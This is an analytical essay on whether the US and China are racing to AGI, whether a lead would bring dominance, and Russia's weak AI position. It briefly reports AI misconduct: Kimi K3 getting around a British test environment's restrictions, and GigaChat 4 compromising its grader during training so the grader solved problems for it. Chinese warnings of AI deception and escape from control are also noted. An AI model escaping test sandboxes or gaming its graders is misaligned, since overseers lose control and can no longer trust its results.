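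Two commissioners explained their reasoning to Axios (2025). Michael Kuiken said the United States should assume that China could surprise it at any time, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. Asked about losing control of AGI, he acknowledged risks but said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one.

Kuiken has a point, because a secret project might come to light too late. But missing evidence still counts for something. Suppose someone initially sees a 30 per cent chance that China has a state project to reach AGI first, and thinks such a project would have a 60 per cent chance of leaving visible signs. If no signs appear, the chance that the project exists falls to:

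(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15 per cent

If the project had only a 20 per cent chance of being visible, the result would be about 26 per cent. The calculation assumes that a China without such a project would show no signs of one. Large data centres are hard to hide, so the earlier, higher estimate of visibility seems more accurate for a project that is well under way. An early decision made in private would be much harder to detect.

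Critics compare the commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than the United States planned to deploy. The Air Force had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed they were producing that many. Later intelligence showed that the Soviet Union had four.

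The comparison is useful but imperfect. Most of the Soviet missiles were imaginary, but anyone can test Chinese models, which are only months behind American ones. Chinese leaders' intentions are uncertain. Foreign Policy argues that Washington may be measuring the wrong thing. If China gains its advantage by spreading good-enough AI through its economy and selling it abroad, a faster American race to AGI would do little to counter it.

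### Chinese warnings about AI

Chinese regulators warned about losing control of AI well before the American debate of September 2026. Prothom Alo traces the change through successive versions of a safety framework issued under China's internet regulator:

- The 2024 version said that future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with people for control.
- The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles.
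- The 2026 version, published on 14 September, warned that AI increasingly engages in deception, and that its development shows a self-accelerating trend that could exceed human control, according to Mint and The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. In November, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, went further. Published under the pen name Qing Yuan, it said that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI might develop its own goals during an intelligence explosion and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs cautions that the essay may reflect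 only the journal's view, and that some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress.

There are good reasons to suspect that China's warnings about AI are positioning. Xi followed his call for human control with a criticism of countries that stretch the idea of national security, a clear reference to American chip controls. *Qiushi* made the same complaint, and the Global Times commentary *China-US collaboration in AI not an option but an imperative* accuses people in Washington of using AI risk as a pretext for tighter chip controls. On 14 September the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering". Rediff's *Why China Is Pushing For International AI Governance* (2026) reports that the ministry's spokesman called the next day for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control". Beijing seems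 happy to discuss the danger as long as the remedy is global governance, in which it would have a large say, and not a pause that might keep it behind.

But positioning does not fully explain the warnings. The regulator's began in 2024 and appear in documents written largely for Chinese developers, who are an unlikely audience for diplomatic propaganda. On 27 November *Qiushi*'s website republished the part of the essay that warned about human survival, but left out the complaint about export controls. Chinese models have also misbehaved, as in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment.

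The concern is probably sincere, but it has had little effect on the pace of development. The 2026 framework contains recommendations. The *Qiushi* essay calls for red lines and emergency plans, but it proposes that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, which would do little about an AI that threatened human survival. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman of Huawei, even suggested that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "also feel the risks", though he acknowledged the need for balance.

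Chinese warnings that AI could escape human control are weaker evidence against a race than they appear. As ChinaTalk's believer points out, nobody fears extinction from a technology they consider impossible. If Chinese leaders really believe the warnings, they must also think AI could become extremely powerful, and this might tempt them to build it first.

### How American policy could start a race

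Critics of racing warn that an American race to AGI would provoke China to race too. Political scientists call this a "security dilemma", in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel threatened, and they respond in kind. A mistaken American belief that China is racing could start it. If the United States announced a crash programme, Chinese leaders who had thought AGI was distant might conclude that the Americans knew something they did not. American analysts would then see China's response as proof that they had been right.

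Something similar has already happened with chips. China had wanted its own semiconductor industry for decades, but Chan says the American controls of 2019 to 2023 sent "shockwaves" through the party and made self-sufficiency a much higher priority. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese companies had about 41 per cent.

Each government can also quote the other as proof of a race. On the day Chen's article appeared, Trump said "whoever wins AI wins", which a Chinese official could cite as readily as an American could cite Chen.

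More careful language from Washington might not prevent a race. AlphaGo, ChatGPT and Mythos each prompted a reaction in China, and all three were company products. If an American company came visibly close to AGI, Beijing might start a race whatever Washington had promised. The security dilemma is still a good reason to avoid declaring a race on weak evidence.

### What would settle the question

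Some developments would say little either way. China would keep releasing better models, subsidising chips and giving speeches about human control whether or not its leaders wanted to reach AGI first. Other observations would be more informative:

- **Concentrated compute.** The government might pool companies' chips in one state-directed project. In early 2025 ChinaTalk's sceptic described China's chips as scattered among small and often underused clusters, even though the country had enough for several clusters of 100,000. A change would be strong evidence of a race.
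- **Foreign chips.** If Beijing suddenly encouraged companies to buy every Nvidia chip they legally could, it would suggest that speed had become more important than self-sufficiency.
- **Official targets.** A date and a budget for AGI would mean far more than another promise to explore it, particularly if the accompanying documents made clear that the phrase meant human-level AI.
- **Secrecy.** Leading companies might stop releasing weights on government orders. If they stopped for commercial reasons, it would mean much less.

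Z.ai's Touch High Project, which so far appears to be the company's own, may provide an earlier test because it aims directly at self-improving AI. If the state gave it pooled chips and priority over commercial work, the case for a government race would become much stronger. If regulators limited how far the company could automate its research, and enforced the limit even though it made China less competitive, their warnings about losing control would be easier to believe.

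## Whether arriving first would bring lasting dominance

The belief that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the rest combines two claims, that its lead would grow because AI would help it build better AI, and that it could turn the lead into power over its rivals. Either claim could be true without the other. A country might stay years ahead but gain little power from it, or gain a great deal from a lead of a few months.

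### How a lead could grow

Technological leads usually shrink, because followers can copy what works and skip the leader's mistakes. AI may be different because it can help with AI research. If a company's best model speeds up its researchers, the next model arrives sooner and speeds them up further. A follower's model helps its researchers too, but probably less.

At the current pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a seven-month lag is about 8 points. If both countries doubled their pace, the same lag would be about 16 points.

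The gap would grow much faster if only the leader sped up. Suppose the leader moves to 28 points a year while the follower stays at 14:

| | Gap in points | Time since the leader had the follower's ability | Time the follower needs to reach the leader's present ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 7 months | 7 months |
| After one year | 22 | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| After two years | 36 | 15.5 months | 31 months |

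A lead is usually measured by how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. This lag would be slow to show a runaway lead. After two years it would have roughly doubled, while the time the follower needed to catch up would have more than quadrupled.

A lead could also grow without AI doing any research. Wide use of AI can produce experience that improves the technology, and the income can pay for more hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, modelled this feedback in two competing economies and tracked the gaps between them in AI quality, adoption and hardware. Across thousands of simulations with different assumptions, copying and slow investment sometimes eroded the lead, while in other runs the feedback turned a modest lead into extreme dominance.

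A much simpler formula shows why the outcome can go either way. If feedback widens the gap by a share a each year and copying narrows it by a share b, then:

next year's gap = this year's gap × (1 + a − b)

If a is 50 per cent and b is 30 per cent, a gap of 8 points grows to about 20 in five years. If b is 60 per cent instead, the gap shrinks to less than 5. Nobody has good measurements of either number. Sytsma's model also assumes that AGI can fully replace human labour and that nobody loses control of it, so it may exaggerate how easily a leader could extend its lead.

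### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

The most direct evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. On Anthropic's own version of Epoch's index, the pace was 1.9 times the earlier one (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

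METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the increase. If so, the pace would have risen by only about a fifth without AI's contribution.

These estimates are uncertain. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. That could mean Anthropic was pulling ahead of other companies, but METR also suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models were less tuned to the tests.

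Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March 2026 to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models.

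Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to hand over. The Russian site iXBT reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that people still supplied most of the main ideas behind OpenAI's latest models. The same article put OpenAI's measure of frontier progress at 16.4 index points a year since August 2025, which is 17 per cent above Epoch's trend and far from double it.

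The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark automatically, and real work is messier. He points out that from June to October, the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly than popular forecasts implied. This is a good reason to doubt the most dramatic forecasts, but research can still accelerate even if agents fail at most long tasks.

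Faster researchers do not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence. If AI made half of the work 12 times as fast and left the other half unchanged, the total time would fall to 54 per cent of the original (1/2 + 1/24), making research about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did the first half instantly, research would be only twice as fast.

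The next large acceleration may therefore depend on the tasks that are hardest to automate. OpenAI has named these tasks and compute as possible constraints, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

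### What could keep the gap from growing

If Anthropic's acceleration came from better methods rather than extra training compute, rivals may be able to copy it. Training methods are much easier to steal than data centres, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Methods can also spread without spying, because researchers change jobs and companies guess at each other's methods from the finished models.

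The AI that helps with research is harder to copy, but Chinese companies may only have to wait for it. Suppose an American model doubles the pace of research, and China gets an equally useful model seven months later. The gap would grow from about 8 points to 16 in that time, then stop growing once China's research sped up too. The lead would keep growing only if AI kept making research faster, or if China gained less from equally good models.

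China might well gain less than the United States from arriving first, because it has fewer chips. A shortage of compute could slow an intelligence explosion in the United States, but it would slow a Chinese one more. In a collection from Perry World House and RAND, former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage likewise expects compute to be the main limit on rivals that steal American models.

China's shortage of chips appears to be a far greater handicap than having slightly worse coding agents. In a survey, OpenAI researchers were asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute. They apparently valued the agents about as much as going from 70 per cent of their compute to all of it, an increase of 43 per cent. Epoch estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. The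 comparison is between a quick survey answer and a rough national estimate, and the result could change as the agents improve.

In the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, Sam Roggeveen quotes Dan Wang, a writer on Chinese technology, who doubts that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive strategic advantage because Chinese companies would probably follow closely. Wang argues that unless the advantage were decisive immediately, the United States might lose its monopoly, as it lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb after four years. Roggeveen replies that getting the bomb first mattered enormously in the Second World War, although it is less clear that coming second made much difference in the Cold War.

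The evidence so far fits a US lead that is growing in ability but fairly steady in months. Epoch's latest estimate of how far China lags is close to its average up to 2025, even though METR's data suggest that Anthropic had been accelerating for about a year. However, that acceleration is recent, and Epoch's index covers only released models.

### Turning a lead into power

In CNAS's report, Jacob Stokes describes five mechanisms by which AGI could change the balance of power between the United States and China:

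1. faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
2. more influence over the information that people around the world receive
3. new military capabilities
4. large-scale misalignment or loss of control
5. political effects that follow from the technology

The fourth and fifth could both harm the country that built the AGI. Stokes worries that AGI could damage social cohesion, so he recommends programmes to cushion its effects on society. A government that won the race and then faced mass unemployment might have less power to use abroad.

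The other three require a country to put AGI to use, which Stokes warns could fail or cost too much. Even if the effort succeeds, it will take time. If the leader needs two years to build a new weapon and the follower catches up in seven months, the leader will not have the advantage it expected.

James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that an AGI might have brilliant ideas for drone swarms, for example, but people would still have to set up factories and production processes, and the armed forces would have to make thousands of decisions about how to use the swarms. The Cipher Brief's opinion article says that the US military can take more than a year just to certify a supplier and its AI model, which is longer than the current American lead.

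Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence would also shorten these delays by automating the factories and the design work. Software weapons may not need factories. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* says superintelligence might produce a "wonder weapon" able to override cyber defences and disable an enemy's command systems. A short lead is most likely to matter in hacking, where a government could use a new ability within days, but the victim could also start repairing its systems quickly.

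Economic power takes longer to build. *Situational Awareness* suggests that growth could reach tens of per cent a year, and that the leading countries' economies would dwarf those of other countries within a decade. The essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that a country might gain a decisive advantage through such growth without attacking anyone.

Suppose a country produces a quarter of the world's output and grows by 30 per cent a year, while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. It would produce half the world's output in almost five years and 90 per cent in about 14. But if everyone else caught up after one year and also grew by 30 per cent, its share would stop rising at about 30 per cent. Growth that kept accelerating would make a one-year lead more valuable, because the leader would gain more in that year. Even so, economic dominance seems to require a lead that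 lasts for years or keeps growing.

### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

To dominate China or Russia militarily, the leader would also need to neutralize their nuclear weapons. Situational Awareness predicts an "impenetrable missile defense", and Rendall and colleagues describe fears that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the weapons countries rely on to survive a first strike.

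Fearon thinks these fears are probably mistaken. He argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. An attacker would have to stop almost every weapon, since even one could destroy a city.

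Suppose a country has hidden 200 nuclear weapons, and an AI-guided attack has a 99 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attack has only about a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all (0.99^200), and on average two would survive. If the attacker has overestimated its technology and the real chance is 90 per cent, about 20 would survive. Fearon points out that nobody could test such an attack in advance, so its planners would struggle to know which figure was right.

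The defender could also respond, even without AGI:

- It could disconnect its nuclear command system from outside networks, to prevent hacking.
- It could build more weapons or new kinds of them, to restore its ability to retaliate.
- If missile defences became too good, it could smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's cities in advance, perhaps along the routes that drug smugglers use.

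The calculation may overstate how hard the attack would be, because the chances may not be independent. A single cyberattack on the command system could disable every weapon at once. Disconnecting the system would not help if AI could blackmail or manipulate the people who operate it. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, though he suspects nuclear weapons would then be a fairly minor problem.

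He also argues that policy can't be discussed sensibly if people may imagine any ability that physics allows. This is fair, but nobody knows the limits of superintelligence. According to LawAI's commentary, Aschenbrenner could be right, but this remains uncertain.

For a lead of months or a few years, Fearon's argument seems stronger. The leader would have to invent the technology, deploy it on a huge scale and trust it with the survival of its own cities before the rival caught up or found a countermeasure. If the lead grew to the equivalent of several decades, it would be much harder to be confident that deterrence would hold.

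Deterrence could also survive and become more dangerous. In a November 2025 interview, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two, both of the Carnegie Endowment, say they think AI could start arms races, encourage riskier nuclear postures and leave leaders very little time to respond. Fearon's example of smuggled bombs shows how dangerous a successful countermeasure could be.

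Nuclear weapons would protect a country only against some kinds of dominance. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can hold out against a stronger opponent. China could therefore probably resist demands that threatened the Communist Party's survival, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over lost export markets. Countries without nuclear weapons or a nuclear-armed ally would not have this protection.

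### Leading in different parts of AI

Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) that the competition consists of four races rather than one: advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons. The United States leads in models and has a larger lead in computing infrastructure. China could lead in spreading cheaper models abroad and putting AI into machines and factories. Kahl thinks the most plausible result is an "asymmetric" form of bipolarity, in which neither country wins outright.

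The opinion article in The Cipher Brief goes further, arguing that economic advantage comes from spreading AI through the economy first. It cites more than 700 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models. The downloads suggest that China is good at spreading technology, but they are a poor measure of national power. The article also puts the lag in models at two to three months, well below Epoch's estimate.

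The argument has some historical support. A paper from OpenAI on international security argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic changes have often affected the balance of power more than particular weapons. Its examples include the marine chronometer, a clock used to find longitude at sea, which was made for commercial navigation but also helped European navies reach places that had been safe from them. *Engines of power* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, argues that electricity changed armed forces widely but slowly, and that those able to draw on a strong civilian industry benefited most.

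The inventor of a general-purpose technology does not always gain the most from it. CFR's *AI's Economic Winners* warns that the United States and China may not benefit the most economically from AI, even though they lead in frontier models.

These arguments are strongest if AI remains a tool that people have to adapt to each industry. AGI might be able to do much of that work itself. A country with millions of AI systems working as engineers could redesign its factories faster than one that had to train people, and Kahl's separate contests might then merge into one. That country would still need robots, electricity and machine tools, which China produces in large quantities. If AGI arrives gradually, Kahl's divided outcome seems more likely than dominance by either country.

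### Early signs of a runaway lead

A large gap at one moment could be either temporary or the start of something permanent. How the gap changes is more informative:

| What to watch | If the lead is running away | If the lead is temporary |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in months | It keeps growing despite new Chinese models | It returns to about the same level after each one |
| Pace of progress | Only the leader accelerates | The follower accelerates some months later |
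| Main research ideas | AI produces more and more of them | People still produce most of them |
| Copying | Each new American model takes longer to match | Rivals match each one in about the same time |
| Use of AI | The leader's income and experience pay for a growing lead in chips and models | Rivals gain as much from cheaper models |

Sytsma recommends tracking how fast each country puts AI to use, how much it invests in hardware and how much using AI improves its models. In his simulations, the trailing country could do far more to prevent dominance while the gap was small. If AI research itself was driving the gap, little worked once that process had begun.

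Public models may reveal a runaway lead too late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's released models alone could show a jump with Mythos but no lasting change of pace. The acceleration becomes clear only when METR adds the unreleased models. People with inside access can also disagree about what they see. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

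OpenAI has proposed that companies all publish how well their models predict unfamiliar text after the first stage of training. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes this but notes that companies use different data and divide text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. The measure also ignores later training, and shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although GPT-5.2 was far better. A government that relied on this measure alone would have missed most of the progress between the two models.

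Better measurements of progress toward AGI could calm the rivalry or make it worse. Sarah Kreps, in the Perry World House and RAND collection, argues that countries are most likely to miscalculate when they cannot tell how close their rivals are to AGI, so visible progress could make a crisis less likely. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, however, teams took more risks when they could see each other's capabilities. Much would depend on the gap between the two countries. A small, steady gap might reassure both governments, but if it were widening, the country behind would have reason to act soon, before it lost its chance.

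## Russia's position

In September 2017, Vladimir Putin told Russian pupils that whoever led in artificial intelligence would become "the ruler of the world", as Meyer (2017) reported in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. He also called a monopoly on AI "strongly undesirable" and promised to share Russian know-how, according to Amwal Al Ghad's *Putin: Leader in artificial intelligence will rule world*.

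On 26 November 2026, Putin took back the first remark. Speaking in Moscow at the annual AI conference of Sber, a state-controlled bank, he said that the situation had changed "radically" and that owning even the latest AI no longer guaranteed technological superiority (TASS's *IN BRIEF: President Putin's key statements at AI Journey conference*). He also complained that the most advanced models were increasingly expensive and warned of the risk to banks that lend for them, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). Russia cannot afford a race, which gives Putin an obvious reason to say that winning it matters less.

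Other Russian officials still describe the country as a contender. Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs parliament's information policy committee, said in July 2026 that China, the United States and Russia were the three countries in the race. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026) quotes him and shows that little supports his claim.

### Chips, electricity, money and people

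Russia cannot make advanced processors. Its chip designers relied on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which stopped deliveries after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, leaving more than 300,000 Russian-designed processors stuck in Taiwan, according to The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency*. Baikal, one of the designers, expects to launch chips for AI around 2029 or 2030.

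Russia imported 84 per cent fewer AI chips in 2024 than before the war, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis of trade data carried by To Vima. The figure misses some shipments through third countries, which were once large. In 2024, journalists reported that Indian companies had sent Russia servers containing $300 million worth of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 a chip, that would be about 10,000 chips, enough to complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 290 days. But Novaya Gazeta Europe, an exiled Russian newspaper, reports that this grey market shrank from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026.

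Under its national AI strategy, the Russian government wants to raise domestic computing capacity from 0.073 exaflops to 1 exaflop by 2030, according to *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). An exaflop is 10^18 operations a second, so the target could amount to only 1,000 H100s. If it counts more precise operations, as supercomputer operators often do, it would equal perhaps 15,000 to 30,000 H100s, because an H100 performs those operations much more slowly. Even 30,000 H100s would be about 1 per cent of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China already had in April 2026.

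bne IntelliNews puts Russia's total data-centre capacity at 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, while The Russia Program puts it at 2.6 gigawatts for April 2024. The lower estimate is roughly what one American site, xAI's campus outside Memphis, uses or will use. Utilities around Moscow are refusing to connect new data centres. But one large training run would use only a few per cent of even 1.2 gigawatts, so the shortage of chips limits the training of a single model more than the supply of electricity does.

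All Russian companies together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together plan at least 250 times as much capital spending for 2026.

Russia has long had excellent mathematicians and programmers, but many left after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Maksut Shadayev, the minister for digital development, said in December 2022 that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the industry's workforce, had gone abroad and not come back. Probably few of them were AI researchers, but a frontier laboratory depends on a small number of very good people. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) gives the example of Arkady Volozh, who founded Yandex, Russia's main search engine. His new company, Nebius, operates from the Netherlands and has a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with computing power for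 AI. Although the Russian government cannot make graduates stay, it plans to increase the number of AI graduates from about 3,000 in 2022 to 15,500 a year by 2030.

### Russian models and their Chinese foundations

Sber makes the GigaChat family of models. Yandex makes YandexGPT and Alice AI, and T-Bank, the phone operator MTS and the online retailer Wildberries make smaller families. Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main ones and concluded that all except GigaChat are based on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family.

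A developer that builds on Qwen starts training from Alibaba's finished weights instead of random numbers, then continues training on its own data, much of it in Russian. According to Yandex's documentation for Alice AI, this cuts the time needed by an order of magnitude, and T-Bank estimates that it cuts the cost by up to 90 per cent. In July 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, accused Yandex of merely fine-tuning Qwen, which Yandex denied, according to Respublica. Yandex may well have done much more than light fine-tuning, but by its own account it started from Alibaba's weights.

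GigaChat may be less independent than Sber suggests. Its developers acknowledge that DeepSeek's V3 inspired the design, and The Russia Program mentions reports that Sber's models build on Chinese ones.

Russian law now reflects this dependence. An AI law that came into force in September 2026 recognises "sovereign" models, which a Russian developer must control throughout and be able to reproduce in full, and "national" models, which may contain foreign open-licence components. According to Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence*, the law also defines a large foundation model as one that can perform tasks at a level comparable to human cognitive abilities. Lawmakers evidently meant this definition to cover today's chatbots, although taken literally it sounds like AGI.

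In November 2024, Sber announced that GigaChat MAX had scored 80 per cent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects (The Moscow Times, *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language*, 2025). GPT-4 had scored 86 per cent in March 2023, so Russia was more than 20 months behind on this test. In June 2026, Sber's deputy head, Alexander Vedyakhin, said that the models Sber was offering to foreign governments would at first be "not as smart as Anthropic, Grok, or DeepSeek" (Bryanski and Fabrichnaya, *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*).

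Sber makes much stronger claims for GigaChat 4, which it released on 26 November 2026. In Sber's own tests, the model scored 86 in Russian conversation, against 82 for Qwen 3.5 and 73 for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, and beat both at programming (Business News This Week's *Sber unveils GigaChat 4, model capable of operating autonomously*). If GigaChat 4 really matched GLM-5.3 in general ability, Russia would be less than a year behind the United States.

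That would be a remarkable result for a company with so few chips, and there is little evidence for it. Sber chose the tests and compared its model only with open-weight ones, leaving out the leading American models. A company's own choice of tests can make its model look better than it is, as happened with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Outsiders can now download GigaChat 4 and check the result, but they have had little more than a week to do so. Novaya Gazeta's earlier tests, in which GigaChat failed fairly basic tasks, predate the new model and cannot replace a proper evaluation.

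Sber's announcement lists an incident that matters for safety among GigaChat 4's accomplishments. During training, the model compromised the system that was supposed to mark its answers, so that the system began solving the mathematics problems for it.

Russian businesses are using Chinese AI models rather than waiting for domestic ones to catch up. On Yandex's own platform for business customers, Yandex models processed only 54 per cent of the text in the first half of 2026, while the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek together processed almost 35 per cent (Meduza, *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia*, 2026).

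### AI on the battlefield

Russia matters most today for its use of small, cheap AI. The Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that originally cost about $300, has a basic vision system. Once an operator has chosen a target, the drone can follow it by contrast and movement even if jamming cuts the radio link. Russian forces launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 version in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 of the more sophisticated Lancet, which costs around $50,000.

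The V2U, a Russian attack drone, carries a small Nvidia computer and a vision network that picks out vehicles, buildings and people. In May 2025 a group of seven reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. Ukrainian specialists found mobile-network modems in the V2Us they recovered that summer, but no means of communication in those from October and November, which is strong evidence that nobody was steering the later drones. CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. The claim that the drones coordinate by recognising marks on one another's wings is an inference from images, as CSIS acknowledges.

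Neither drone needs anything like AGI, and chip controls designed to stop large training runs do little against them. CSIS examined a Ukrainian database of electronics from captured Russian drones and found 705 parts relevant to AI. American companies had made about 57 per cent of the processors. Most were ordinary commercial parts, which are very hard to keep out of a country.

Success with drones is also weak evidence that Russia can build general systems, because Russia has done best with narrow functions that solve an immediate problem at the front. The company Kronshtadt promised AI-controlled drone swarms but never verifiably fielded one, and by August 2025 industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy.

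### Hacking, theft and influence

Russian intelligence services can improve their hacking without a Russian frontier model by running a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines. They also have a record of breaking into well-defended companies. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that hackers working for Russia's foreign intelligence service had accessed its senior leaders' emails, and it later said they had also accessed some of its source code. Russia is clearly among the states that RAND's upper security levels are meant to stop, although the Microsoft breach does not show that it could steal a frontier model's weights, which laboratories may guard more carefully.

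Russia has little chance of training a leading model itself, so stealing one would be unusually attractive. Like China, it would have too few chips to make full use of a stolen model. But a few servers can run one copy of a large model, and a few copies might be enough to search for weaknesses in a power grid. A stolen model would therefore be far more useful to Russia as a weapon than for competing to develop artificial general intelligence.

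Russia's security services also struggle to turn AI into working tools. The FSB, the domestic security service, planned an AI assistant that would combine media monitoring with closed databases, but its contractor never delivered a working system, according to *Russian Security Service Planned AI Tool to Track Media* (Feoktistov and Koroleva, 2026).

Propaganda may require less engineering. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which DeepSeek used Kremlin terms, such as "special military operation" for the invasion of Ukraine, in 29 per cent of its Russian-language answers. Models learn from the text available in a language, so a government that dominates Russian-language media can influence foreign models without access to them. Putin has warned of the reverse effect, that models trained on foreign values could shape Russian minds.

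Sber is also marketing its technology to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America that want an alternative to Western AI. The main concern in the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* is who would control updates, content filters and customers' data. A government that depended on Russia for these could find it hard to switch suppliers, even if better models were available elsewhere.

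### Dependence on China

Russia gets restricted Western electronics mainly through China, and many of the AI models it uses are Chinese. The two governments have discussed the military use of AI, and in January 2025 Putin told Sber to work more closely with Chinese partners. These ties do not necessarily mean that a Chinese lead in AI would also be a Russian one.

Russia may not be able to rely on China for chips. Chinese chip factories have declined to make Russian designs because they fear American sanctions. Herman Gref, the head of Sber, said in May 2026 that he hoped to run the bank's GigaChat model on Chinese chips, but Reuters reported that Sber has to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's. Huawei cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers, so Russia will probably have to wait.

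China has repeatedly called for international limits on fully autonomous weapons, while Russian officials want as few limits as possible. Putin often warns that someone could "press a button" and leave Russia's technology useless, as he thinks Western suppliers did in 2022. Building on Alibaba's Qwen models makes Russia less vulnerable to the United States, but it makes Russian progress depend on Alibaba and the Chinese government. If China decided its best models were too valuable to publish, Russian developers could keep the weights they had already downloaded but would lose access to the next generation.

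### A minor party or a danger in itself

Russia is hardly a competitor in the race to build AGI. CSIS concludes that it is not competing at the frontier, and the historian Chris Miller calls it a "bit player" in *In the global AI boom, Russia is conspicuously absent*. Kiselev doubts that money would fix this, because he blames weak property rights and courts that do not protect entrepreneurs. Gateway House, an Indian think tank, takes a more favourable view, pointing out that Russia's AI sector survived the departure of Western companies and became more self-reliant. But surviving is much easier than reaching AGI first, so Karp overstates what Russia can do when he names it beside China as a country that might "own AI".

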